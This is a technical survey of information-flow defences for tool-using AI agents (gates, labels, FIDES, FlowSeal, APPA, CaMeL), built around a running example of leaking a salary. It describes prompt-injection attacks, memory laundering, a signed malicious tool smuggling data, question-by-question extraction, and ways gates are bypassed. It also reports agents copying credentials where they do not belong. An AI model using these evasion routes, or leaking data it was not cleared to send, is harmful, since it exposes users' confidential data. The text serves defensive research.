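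Wang would halt a roll-out over any unexplained bypass, and warns that finding none doesn't prove there are none. Wang's own prototype doesn't meet the standard. The program that carries out approved actions holds the privileged token, so a malicious version of it could act without approval. The receiving service checks a receipt supplied by the caller but doesn't independently confirm that the gate recorded it.

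Leaving even one route ungated can undo much of the gate's protection. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents copy passwords and access keys to the wrong place during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They planted distinctive fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then searched the agents' later tool calls for them. Even on tasks that didn't require copying credentials, the five models tested did so in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

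They also tested a taint guard, which blocks a write if it contains a credential that arrived from a registered source. The test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on nine categories of task that differed in where the data came from and where it went. In eight categories, no credentials got through. In the ninth, the agent moved material from web pages into local files or databases, and credentials got through in 18 of 39 runs (46.2%). In those runs, credentials also arrived through a tool for fetching web pages, which the guard didn't register as a source. This omission probably explains the leaks, because the fake credentials were long, distinctive strings, the easiest kind of value to match.

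These figures come from a correction to the paper. An earlier version described the test as a simulation on recorded runs from five models. Li and colleagues withdrew that description and the claims based on it, and now report a live run on one model. The unguarded runs they used for comparison were three months older and differed in code and often in task wording, so the test can't measure how much the guard helped overall. In a better-controlled trial of the web category alone, the guard reduced the share of runs with a leak from 79.5% to 51.3%.

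### Documents

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, put a gate between an assistant and a store of documents. The assistant has no credentials of its own and gets exactly the permissions of the person using it. Retrieval follows a fixed order:

1. The assistant sends a query.
2. A search component returns the identifiers of documents that might match, without their contents.
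3. The gate checks each document's label against the person's role and assignments.
4. The store releases the documents that pass.
5. Those documents enter the model's context.

If the system ranked documents by their contents before checking permissions, the order of the results could leak information. For example, if Maya searched for "severance", a gap at the top of the results would reveal that a document she can't read matches her search.

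Thornton and colleagues use a medical clinic as their example. Each document's label lists the roles that may read it and a sensitivity level. For a patient's record, the clinic must also have assigned that patient to the person asking, so a doctor can't open the record of another doctor's patient. No wording of the request, however persuasive, can change the gate's decision.

In a test of the gate, 24 simulated people each requested all 105 documents in a synthetic collection. The gate permitted 259 of the 2,520 requests and refused the rest, and every decision matched the policy. The code followed its rules in this test, so any wrong decision would have come from a wrong label or assignment.

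Labelling thousands of documents by hand is slow, so Thornton and colleagues tried having six language models do it, then ran the same 2,520 requests through the same gate. They also had each model label the documents five times and counted the decisions that changed.

| Model that wrote the labels | Sensitivity correct | Permitted roles correct | Requests wrongly allowed | Requests wrongly refused | Decisions that changed over five runs |
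| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were fairly good at describing what a document contains but much worse at deciding who may read it, because the document often doesn't contain that information. For example, a table of salaries doesn't show whether Tom may see it. Taking a majority vote over the five runs didn't help much. With Sonnet 5's majority labels, the gate wrongly allowed 66 of the 2,520 requests, more than with the labels from any single run.

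One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The changes between runs don't depend on those labels, though. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model draft each document's description and an accountable person approve the list of readers.

Their labels apply to whole documents. Agents often search collections that software has split into passages, and each passage needs its own label. A passage can inherit its document's label, but if one file holds both prices and salaries, the prices become as restricted as the salaries.

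The Conductor also controls only what the assistant receives. Maya is allowed to read the salary file, so the gate supplies it, but nothing in the design checks the later email to Lena.

### Labels that travel with results

To check that email, the gate needs the salary file's label as well as its contents. The label can't be text in the model's context, because an attacker could put a fake label in a web page. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how to send labels separately in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for extra information. Software on either side of the MCP connection reads and writes this field, so the model can't change it.

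GitHub's MCP server can now return such labels. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Each result has its own label, so a single file-reading tool can return both kinds of data. SAMOS couldn't handle this case because it labelled whole tools. Ntousakis suggested a remedy much like labelling each result. Microsoft's format can also give one field of a result a different label from the rest.

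GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental mode that uses these labels. The mode updates the context label after every tool result, attaches the label to the next call and checks that call against a policy. So far it covers only some of GitHub's own tools and no other MCP servers.

For servers that return no labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to describe the output format, write a function that works out the result's label and choose a policy. It takes less work to assume that everything in a call's arguments may appear in the result. The gateway can then treat results from the open web as untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login as private. This is safe but causes more overtainting.

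Correct labels don't prevent a leak if the policy doesn't check them. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel looks up the channel's members and requires the user's approval if any of them aren't allowed to read the message. But it skips this check when everything in the context is trusted. The policy therefore stops a stranger's text from triggering a leak, but not a leak caused by the model's own mistake. If Maya's assistant had read only trusted internal files, the policy would let it post Tom's pay in a channel that includes Lena.

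### Tools that keep data between calls

A server usually works out a reply's label from the data involved in that call. But many tools run as a single process for the whole session and can retain data from earlier calls. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, give the example of a tool that extracts text from scanned documents. It receives a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in the next. To process the invoice, it contacts an outside service that is allowed to see invoices, and it hides the salary sheet in the same request. The gate allows the request because the destination is on the approved list and the call's label covers only the invoice.

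They built a malicious tool of this kind with a valid publisher's signature and tested it against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and internet hosts a tool can reach. In its stronger settings, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host, but it missed the data hidden in the approved request in every trial under all seven settings. An honest tool with a badly designed cache could cause a similar leak by accident.

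Germline execution starts the tool once and never gives that original process any user data. For each call, the system makes copies of the process, gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, and deletes the copies afterwards. The system stores anything the tool needs to remember outside the copies, separated by who may see it. The hidden code still runs, but it can't send the salary sheet to the outside service because the copy that contacts that service never received it.

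Aun and colleagues detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs. Data leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs with other defences or with part of their own system removed. A call that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool for every call. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it depends on the operating system keeping the copies isolated.

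### Notes the agent writes for itself

Labels can also get lost in an agent's memory. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's web page that gives a false new email address for Lena, and saves a summary as a note. A week later it retrieves the note and sends the draft contract to that address. The assistant wrote the note, so checking the note's author doesn't reveal that the address came from a stranger's page.

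*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records each note's "parents", the earlier entries that went into it, and gives each note a trust level. A digital signature covers the parents and the trust level. If someone changes the trust level, the signature no longer matches. A tamper-evident log records every note and every deletion.

Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for external material, so a higher number means less trust. A new note c takes its level from its parents p:

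trust(c) = the maximum over all parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p).

The weight w(p, c) is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how much the parent influenced the note, and τ is a threshold. The term 1[…] is 1 if the weight exceeds τ and 0 otherwise, so the note gets the worst trust level among the parents that seem to have influenced it. Ouyang and Hou prove that untrusted status survives any number of summaries as long as every weight along the way exceeds τ. The simplest setting gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, so the note inherits the context label.

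When the assistant retrieves a note, the system checks the signature and adds the trust level to the text it puts in the context. The gate then refuses sensitive calls that rely on untrusted notes. In the example, it would refuse the call to send the contract to the new address.

MemLineage tracks whether data is trustworthy rather than who may read it. Notes on the salary file need a reader set such as {Maya, Tom}. MemLineage's records could hold one in the same way, but Ouyang and Hou didn't test this.

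MemLineage reports three scripted attacks on memory. Signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. Because the scripts didn't use a live model, these results show only that the mechanism works as designed. Another test used GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a defence, a malicious document from one session triggered an unwanted email in the next session in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage, this never happened, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16%.

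Ouyang and Hou also measured how much work a strict context label would block. They took 13 sensitive actions, such as paying a bill, in which the context held both trusted and untrusted material. A gate that applied one label to the whole context blocked all 13. Their own gate checked each argument separately, so the payee could come from a trusted bill but not from a web page. If a trusted value was available, the gate substituted it for the attacker's. It blocked all 13 attacker values and still completed nine of the actions. However, the benchmark specified which values were trusted, and in a real office that information would have to come from labelled sources such as a contacts list.

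The system has a dangerous default. If a note has no parent with a weight above the threshold, MemLineage treats the note as trusted. An agent could therefore launder a web page by saving a summary without recording where it came from. A low weight has the same effect. Suppose a second model estimates the weights, starting at 0.9 for the first summary and falling by 30% with each further summary:

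0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the web page's untrusted status persists through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder the user asked the assistant to save.

A cached answer should also keep the label it had when the agent stored it. A sub-agent should start with the label of whatever the main agent sends it, and its reply should carry that label plus the labels of anything else it reads. Otherwise, the main agent could pass the salary file to a sub-agent and get back an unlabelled summary.

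### Protected records and a second model

Even if every label survives, the final check still overtaints and blocks emails that contain only prices. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) introduced FlowSeal, which avoids this by having a second model examine the email.

The operator first registers each protected record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Ordinary code then intercepts every tool call. When a tool returns data, the code looks for registered records in it and keeps a list of those the agent has seen. When the agent writes to someone outside, the code does one of three things:

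- If the recipient is on the approved list, it allows the message.
- If the recipient is on the banned list, it blocks the message.
- If the recipient is on neither list, it gives the second model the records that the agent has seen and the proposed text. The model answers either SAFE or BLOCKED.

Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly outputs SAFE. The proof therefore guarantees that the check takes place, but a model still judges whether the text came from the record. The second model doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker can't argue with it directly but may still influence the text it judges.

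Suppose Lena isn't on either list and the assistant has read both files. If it emails her a price of €3,900, which matches nobody's pay, the second model should output SAFE, and the email reaches her. If the email contains "4,200", the second model receives the same records and the same text in the price run and the salary run, so it has no basis for treating the two runs differently.

The researchers tested FlowSeal against three new attacks, none of which uses hidden instructions. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked with FlowSeal and with a prompt that tells the agent to follow a strict consent procedure.

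| What the attacker does | Consent procedure in the prompt | FlowSeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list of true and invented facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The second attack is an implicit flow. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves in place are the true ones.

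FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. To measure the second model's contribution, Shim and colleagues replaced it with a fixed answer. When the code blocked every message to an unlisted recipient, 1.3% of items leaked in the shared-page attack, but the agent completed no ordinary tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was unlisted and the records' owners ignored requests for permission. When the code allowed every such message, 24.9% of items leaked.

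FlowSeal can also withhold too much. In a separate test where owners were willing to share their data if asked, it delivered only 32.7% of the items it should have. The other defences delivered between 61% and 86%, partly because their agents asked for permission more often. FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, so these results don't show how it would handle the hidden instruction in Lena's email.

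### Database rows

FlowSeal relies on a model to determine data lineage. For an SQL query, software can work out which rows contributed to each result, because the query specifies exactly how to select, combine and calculate the results. Data Flow Control (DFC), a system from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, uses this to let an operator write rules about where a result may come from.

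Suppose Maya's office keeps prices and salaries in database tables, and the assistant prepares offers by adding rows to a table called Quotes. An operator could adapt one of DAPLab's sample rules:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED PriceList SINK Quotes
CONSTRAINT PriceList.id = Quotes.product_id
       and PriceList.price = Quotes.price
ON FAIL KILL
```

The rule requires any query that adds a quote to read from the price list. The product and the price must match the row that the quote came from, or the whole query fails. The assistant could try to put 4,200 into a quote in several ways:

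| How the assistant gets the number | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The query copies the licence price from PriceList | Allowed |
| The query copies Tom's pay from Salaries | Refused |
| The model types 4,200 into the query | Refused |

The number is the same each time, but the rule depends on its source, which no gate on an email's text could check. The operator would also need a rule that keeps Salaries rows out of Quotes. Otherwise, a query could read both tables and take the number from the wrong one.

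DFC enforces a rule by rewriting the query so that the database checks the condition as the query runs. This avoids recording the full provenance of every row, which DAPLab says can make a query 100 to 1,000 times slower. In DAPLab's example, adding a rule increased a query's running time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds. DFC rewrites the query outside the database, so it works with existing products such as PostgreSQL and Snowflake.

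DAPLab also tested whether language models could do this checking instead. The task used a US tax rule that allows a deduction for only half the cost of a business meal. DAPLab gave the rule, a query that recorded expenses, and the query's results to two frontier models, GPT 5.5 and a version of Claude Opus. In each setting, it tested ten queries, five of which broke the rule. The best accuracy was 50%, and each check took several seconds. GPT 5.5 scored higher than Opus only because it rejected every query.

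A checker that always gives the same answer would also score 50% on this test, so the models showed no ability to apply the rule. The test was small and used only one rule. It was also harder than FlowSeal's task in one respect, because the models didn't see which receipts had contributed to each expense, whereas FlowSeal's second model can compare the protected records with the text directly.

DFC tracks lineage only until data leaves the database. It doesn't yet follow data between tool calls or across turns, so an agent could copy rows into an intermediate table and evade a rule on the original. If the assistant reads a finished quote and then writes an email in its own words, the gate has to rely on the context label again. The office could avoid this by having the mail software insert the price from the Quotes table, much as a sealed read lets software move data that the model hasn't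 seen. Even then, the model chooses which query to run, so something in the salary file could influence which product it quotes.

### What the gate knows about a call

Suppose an operator has met all six conditions. Let R be the set of sources that have entered the context through the gate by the time of a call, including the sources behind any saved notes. Let U be the set of those sources that actually influenced the call. The gate then knows that

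U ⊆ R,

and it knows every member of R. It doesn't know which members of R are in U.

If the salary file isn't in R, the gate can show that the email didn't draw on it through any mediated read. A drop-in gate can't show this, because the assistant may have read the file by a route the gate doesn't observe. If both the price list and the salary file are in R, the gate must treat the email as if it came from both. Controlling the reads makes the context label complete but no more precise.

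The guarantee also covers only data that arrives through the gate, not anything Maya pastes into the chat. The agent's software could give everything she types a cautious label such as {Maya}, but then Maya couldn't have the assistant tell Lena that a meeting has moved to Tuesday. The software could instead ask Maya to label what she pastes, which would make the guarantee depend on her answer.

Developers' instructions and tool descriptions also enter the context, usually without labels. If someone puts a confidential discount in the assistant's standing instructions, the assistant can reveal it even in a session where it has read no files.

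If the company fine-tuned its model on old payroll records, the model might reproduce a salary without reading anything, so the gate would have no read to record. The only safe label for such a model is the join of the labels on all its training data, and every session would have to start with that label.

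## FIDES: carrying labels through the agent's planning loop

Liu's sealed reads let an assistant use the salary file without the model reading it, so the file doesn't restrict later emails. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, builds a similar idea into the agent's planning loop. It labels every message, hides only the results that would restrict the agent, and lets the agent ask limited questions about the hidden data.

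### The basic planner

Costa and colleagues split the agent loop into two parts. The planner decides whether to query the model, call a tool or answer the user, and the planning loop carries out that decision. They begin with a basic planner that shows the model everything, and add labels to it:

1. The planner adds each new message to the history and joins the message's label into the context label.
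2. The loop sends the history to the model and gives the model's reply the context label.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the tool's name and every argument get that label too. The loop checks them against the policy before it runs the tool.
4. The result's label is the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and all the data the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.

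In Maya's office, each label has an integrity part and a set of permitted readers:

| Step | Label of the source | Context label afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya types a request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| The assistant opens the salary file | Trusted, {Maya, Tom} | Trusted, {Maya, Tom} |
| It opens the price list | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, {Maya, Tom} |
| It opens an email from Lena | Untrusted, {Maya, Lena} | Untrusted, {Maya} |

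After the second step, the reader-set policy blocks every email to Lena, as a session budget would. After the fourth step, it also blocks emails to Tom, because Tom is not allowed to read Lena's message.

### Hiding results in variables

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the context label. If the data's label is no stricter, the model gets the data. If it is stricter, FIDES stores the data in a new variable, which is a named slot in the planner's memory that the model can't read. The model gets only the variable's name, so the context label stays the same.

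Suppose the assistant opens the salary file at the start of a session. Its label, {Maya, Tom}, is stricter than the context label, so the model receives only a name such as `#read_file_0#`. The assistant then opens the price list, which the model can read in full. It now has three possible emails to send:

| Email | Label of the body | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The licence price, to Lena | Everyone | Sent |
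| `#read_file_0#`, to Tom | {Maya, Tom} | Sent |
| `#read_file_0#`, to Lena | {Maya, Tom} | Refused |

Before checking a call, the planner replaces each variable name with the stored data and its label. As with a sealed read, the assistant can pass the salary file to Tom and still write to Lena afterwards.

FIDES can also hide part of a result. Each field can have its own label, so the model might see an email's date and sender while the subject and body stay in variables. Arguments can also have different labels from the call itself, so a policy can require that the recipient come from a trusted context but let the body contain untrusted text. The basic planner gives both the same label.

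Variables are enough when a task's steps don't depend on the hidden data. If Maya asks the assistant to send Tom the salary file, it makes the same calls whatever the file contains. But if she asks it to answer Lena's email, it has to find out what Lena wants, and FIDES has hidden the email's text in a variable because the email is untrusted.

### Asking an isolated model

The planner has two ways to find out what a variable contains. One is to inspect it, which puts the contents in the context and joins their label into the context label. If Lena's email contains a hidden instruction to quote the head of payroll's monthly pay, the model then reads that instruction.

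Alternatively, the planner can send a question and the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable whose label is the join of the labels on the context and on everything in the question. The planner can therefore have the salary file summarised and send Tom the summary without reading it. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

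If the planner's next step depends on the answer, the planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format. For Lena's email, it might limit the isolated model to four options: "licence price", "support price", "meeting" and "other". Constrained decoding, a software technique, then prevents the model from producing anything else. The planner inspects the answer, "licence price", and looks it up in the price list. The hidden instruction can make the isolated model choose the wrong option, but it can't reach the planner, because it isn't one of the four options.

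The answer still comes from untrusted text, so its label remains untrusted. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label, and the types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then permit a consequential action after an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not after untrusted free text. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from four options at most two.

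An operator could use the same exception to release confidential data, but several small answers can together reveal the full value. If Tom earns a whole number of euros between €3,000 and €6,000, twelve yes-or-no questions are enough to find the exact figure, since twelve answers can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 values. The type in the label doesn't prevent this, because the join of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no. An operator who declassifies such answers therefore needs a separate limit on how many the planner can collect.

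A hostile email can also corrupt free text from the isolated model, for example by including an instruction to return an empty summary. The planner would still call the right tool with the right recipient, but Tom would receive a blank message. A stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would then block any email that quotes a stranger.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

According to Costa and colleagues, the labelled loop can enforce a combination of explicit secrecy and safety properties. The safety properties are the rules about a single run that Schneider's monitors can enforce, such as a limit of five emails per task. FIDES could check such rules if the loop also kept a history of its actions.

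Explicit secrecy concerns the data that moves along the path the agent actually took. To test for it, we fix the sequence of steps, change the secrets and replay those steps. The public results must stay the same. If *g* is the combined effect of the steps on stored data, the requirement is:

if d₁ and d₂ contain the same public data, then so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

Suppose one tool both looks up Tom's pay and posts it on a public page. If we change his pay from €4,200 to €4,300 and replay the call, the page changes, so the call violates explicit secrecy.

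The formal definition of secrecy is narrower than the phrase "no explicit leaks" suggests, because it keeps the arguments of every call fixed during the replay. If the model reads "4,200" in the salary file and types it into an email to Lena, the replayed email still contains "4,200" after Tom's pay changes. The email therefore satisfies the definition even though it leaks his pay. The label check still blocks it, because the typed text has the context label. An operator therefore relies on the label rules rather than the secrecy definition for data that passes through the model.

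Explicit secrecy also leaves out implicit flows, such as an email whose date depends on Tom's pay. The basic planner's reader-set check would block that email once the salary file is in the context, but FIDES would allow it if the body came from a variable that Lena may read, such as the draft contract. The definition also excludes side channels, such as response times and network message sizes.

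A policy can create exceptions of its own. For most tools that send messages, Costa and colleagues tested a policy that permits a call if the recipients may read the data or if the context is trusted. The second condition, which they call robust declassification, is also in Microsoft's sample policy for Teams. In either policy, it would let an assistant that had read only trusted files send Tom's pay to Lena. To guarantee that no salary reaches Lena, the office would have to enforce the reader-set policy without this exception.

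### What an operator has to trust

FIDES doesn't require the model to recognise or resist prompt injection. It does rely on several other things:

- **Instructions:** the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions must be free of attacks. By default, FIDES also treats them as public.
- **Labels:** each source must have the right label, and so must each field that the tools label separately.
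- **Tools:** a tool must not read or write anything beyond what the loop uses to calculate labels.
- **Enforcement software:** the planning loop, the variable store and the policy engine must work correctly, and nobody may bypass them.
- **Policies:** the rules must identify which actions are consequential and who can observe each one.

The threat model also assumes that attackers can observe the effects of some tool calls, but not the agent's exchanges with its model. The model can still make mistakes. FIDES will stop a mistaken email that breaks a policy, but it won't stop the assistant from sending Lena the wrong public price.

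### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 on AgentDojo, which had 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and averaged the results over five runs.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner with GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With suitable policies, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as calls the policy had blocked. They also exclude injections that only changed the wording of an answer, which FIDES doesn't try to stop, for example by making the assistant recommend a particular hotel.

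Because the policy checks stopped the attacks on both planners, the benefit of hiding data lies in how much ordinary work the agent can still do. These are the average completion rates without attacks, with the four settings weighted equally:

| Model | Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | Basic | 84.0% | 44.4% |
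| o1 | FIDES | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that, with checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These figures are percentage points, and the relative gains are about 19% and 37%. They also report a 6.3% loss of utility with checks off, but this is also in percentage points and applies only to o1. The loss with GPT-4o was 23.7 points, because GPT-4o often failed to use variables and the isolated model correctly.

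The gains also varied by setting. With checks on in both cases, GPT-4o completed 73% of travel tasks with the basic planner but only 41% with FIDES. The policy already permitted many of the travel tools after untrusted reads, so hiding data made those tasks harder with little benefit. The gap was smaller with o1, which completed 75% with the basic planner and 68% with FIDES.

Some failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an injection would have it do, and the policy blocks the payment once the planner has inspected the untrusted file. At least one Slack failure was avoidable. The planner listed all the channels even though the user had already named the right one, and the policy then restricted its next calls because the channel names were untrusted.

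The experiment doesn't measure how well FIDES would handle Maya's salary file. The test version created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and it didn't use constrained decoding. The attacks are also too weak to show whether a defence works on a current model, because even a defence that did nothing would appear to stop them all. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injections in 160 undefended AgentDojo office runs, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%.

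### Planning around the policy

FIDES reduces overtainting only if the planner leaves variables closed when it doesn't need their contents. But the model doesn't know the policies, so it may open a variable and then find that it can't make its next call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduced Prudentia in February 2026 to address this. Prudentia keeps the enforcement in FIDES but gives the planner more information and more options:

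- The tool descriptions include the policies, and the planner keeps track of its own context label.
- Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.
- The planner can ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted.

Suppose Maya receives an email listing ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without her endorsement, she has to approve all ten calls. If she reads the email and endorses it, the planner can make all ten without asking again, but she may overlook a hidden instruction and endorse that too.

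Prudentia has no equivalent for confidential data. Whether sharing a salary is appropriate depends on who will receive it and why, so the user has to approve each call that would release it.

The team tested the planners on AgentDojo and counted how often a person would have to step in during tasks that the agent completed. The test assumed that the person always approved. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

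| Planner | Tasks completed with no human help | Human interventions in total | Tasks completed with unlimited help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 52.0 | 72.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 40.4 | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 41.3 | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 7.3 | 80.0% |

With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia did worse than FIDES. It completed 42.5% of tasks without help and needed 23.8 interventions, while FIDES completed 50.3% and needed 7.8. Planning around a policy seems to require a model that can reason about labels. The intervention count leaves out failed tasks, so a planner that fails often can look better than it is.

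In a separate browser test, Prudentia blocked all attacks and needed no human help. The test was an easy case for variables, because every ordinary task was to upvote or comment on a post, which the agent could do without reading any untrusted text.

The extra planning also costs money. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was about 0.4 cents for the basic planner with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The team hadn't tried to reduce these costs.

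### Recovering from a blocked call

Even a planner that knows the policies will sometimes have a call refused. A label-based refusal is hard to undo because further reading can only make the context label stricter. APPA, which Kravchenko and colleagues published in July 2026, responds to a refusal with a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might complete a required earlier step, have software remove the sensitive details, ask an authorised person or program to approve that exact call, or repeat the read in a separate branch of the conversation.

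A branch starts as a copy of the conversation so far, with the same label. Suppose Maya asks whether anyone on her team earns less than the pay band allows and then wants to write to Lena. The assistant starts a branch, opens the salary file there and returns only "yes" or "no". The software discards the rest of the branch, so the salaries never enter the main conversation.

The fixed format limits how much the branch can reveal, but it doesn't make the answer true or public. An operator has to decide in advance whether a yes-or-no answer about salaries may have a less restrictive label than the salary file. If it must keep the file's label, accepting it restricts the main conversation to {Maya, Tom}. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

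APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, it checks the current label combined with the label of anything the tool will read. Checking the current label alone would approve a single call that reads a confidential file and emails it, because the tool would not have read the file yet. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model can read it.

APPA can also work with unlabelled tools. Suppose the office has an old customer database that returns no labels. APPA marks its results as unknown and lets the assistant continue. If the assistant then tries to email Lena, APPA needs a label to decide whether to allow the email, so it runs a function that the operator has registered to assign one, within a preset limit on how loose the label can be. If no function is registered, APPA blocks the call. An office can therefore start using APPA before it has labelled every tool, though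 a function that assigns too loose a label can still cause a leak.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 24 tasks from a public benchmark and 20 office scenarios of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the prompt. The runs repeat the same 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be.

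With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the office scenarios, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the tool for carrying out suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded in either case, so the recovery methods helped APPA complete more scenarios without weakening its protection in these tests.

Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two configurations of Microsoft's FIDES software. On the office scenarios, these completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. These results are weak evidence about the FIDES design, because the configurations had no rules for several things the scenarios tested, such as exact recipients, required approvals and messages that the agent may send only once. On the public benchmark, with DeepSeek and ordinary prompts, one FIDES configuration completed 72.5% of tasks and APPA completed 64.2%. The FIDES configuration completed more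 because it did not check the route from stored memories to the user. When the prompt encouraged the models to follow embedded instructions, that configuration let through 103 of 150 attacks on memory across the three models.

### What a developer has to change

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents, in May 2026. The feature is experimental and so far works only in Python. Microsoft documents the changes a developer has to make. For Maya's office, a shortened version might be:

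```
@tool
async def read_salaries() -> list[Content]:
    return [Content.from_text(
        load_file("salaries.xlsx"),
        additional_properties={"security_label": {
            "integrity": "trusted",
            "confidentiality": "private"}})]

@tool(additional_properties={
    "max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def email_partner(to: str, body: str) -> dict: ...

agent = Agent(
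    client=main_model,
    tools=[read_salaries, email_partner],
    context_providers=[SecureAgentConfig(
        quarantine_chat_client=second_model)])
```

The first tool labels the salary file as private. The second tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks calls to it once private data is in the context. `SecureAgentConfig` adds label tracking, policy checks and the isolated model to the agent. The developer also has to mark the tools that must not run after the agent has read untrusted text, list the tools that may, and decide whether the framework blocks a call that violates the policy or asks the user to approve it.

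This version is less precise than the design in the paper. Its confidentiality labels have three levels (public, private and user identity) and don't list individual readers. A "private" label can keep Tom's pay from Lena, but an internal email tool that accepts private data could send it to any colleague. The framework also automatically hides only untrusted results. The salary file is trusted, so it enters the model's context and blocks emails to partners for the rest of the run, as it would with the basic planner.

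Forgetting to label a tool can undo the protection altogether. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced the feature, says the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. The later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. That change helps against injection, but an unlabelled salary tool would still return its data as public, and the assistant could send it to Lena. A developer can make private the default, but this leads to more refusals.

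A drop-in gate takes less work to install:

| Task | Drop-in gate with rules on single calls | FIDES in Agent Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect it | Send tool calls through a proxy | Add a component to the agent's code |
| Describe the sources | Set who may read what | Label the data that each tool returns |
| Describe the sinks | Write rules about callers and arguments | Set the trust and confidentiality that each tool accepts |
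| Supply another model | No | Yes, for questions about hidden text |
| Use it with an agent whose code is closed | Yes | No |

Much of the labelling work isn't specific to FIDES. ChainCaps leaves the agent unchanged, but its operator still has to write a manifest for every tool. FIDES also requires changing the agent itself and checking that its model can work with variables. In return, the model can use data without reading it, which a gate on an unchanged agent can't make possible.

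Before enforcing any policies, a developer can run the framework in a mode that tracks labels but blocks nothing. Microsoft recommends this for existing agents, so the developer can use the log to find legitimate calls that the policies would have stopped.

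## CaMeL: tracking each value in a program the model writes

FIDES can keep the salary file in a variable, but any text the planner writes still gets the label of everything the planner has read. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, has the planner write a program before reading any data. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

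### From a request to a program

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the tools' results.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable.
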